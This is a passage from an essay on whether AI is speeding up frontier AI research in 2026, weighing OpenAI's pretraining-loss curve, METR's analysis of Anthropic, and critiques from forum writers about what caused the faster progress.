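In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people forecast advances in AI better than GPT-4o did with the same evidence. On when the advances would happen, people scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this result is little evidence about the best models now and may understate how well they can forecast.

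Even perfect recall of text statistics would not refute the argument's last premise, because knowing a statistic such as burstiness doesn't reveal how it affects training. A model's knowledge of English also helps little with a private collection of hospital records or with text written after its training ended.

### What the faster progress of 2026 shows

If AI researchers had begun to predict results instead of running experiments, signs of it might appear at the leading companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, measured on code from the company that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about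 0.156 a year after that. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

This change is striking because, under a fixed scaling law, steady growth in computing power lowers the loss more and more slowly. It could have come from better methods, better data, a sudden increase in computing power, or a combination. The curve shows only each model's loss and release date, so it can't separate these causes or show how many experiments OpenAI ran. Pachocki's best-known claim about AI's contribution is that it could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, as reported in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

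In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation of the 2026 change. gw argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of human research at once and used spare computing power. gw criticizes METR's post for leaving this out. If gw is right, the sudden improvement was the delayed result of many experiments. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve may be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, but doubts that this explains the curve's shape.

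METR's separate assessment of Anthropic tentatively attributes 80% of a doubling in pace to AI assistance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

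The blogger nostalgebraist disputes the credit given to AI assistance. A late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled about a year later. The second doubling may therefore be due to Anthropic's later adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning rather than AI assistance. This is a serious alternative because few people credited AI assistance for the first doubling.

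Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts METR's explanation and concludes that research labor has already doubled the pace of progress without computing power running short. If so, researchers are getting more out of each unit of computing power, perhaps by running better experiments or by running more of them at a smaller scale. This is not evidence that companies are running fewer experiments. Davidson still thinks computing power could plausibly become a bottleneck later.

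Forecasting a model's loss only partly predicts its behavior. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Later training can also give models with the same pretraining loss very different abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining losses, as Lorica notes, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, largely because of reinforcement learning.
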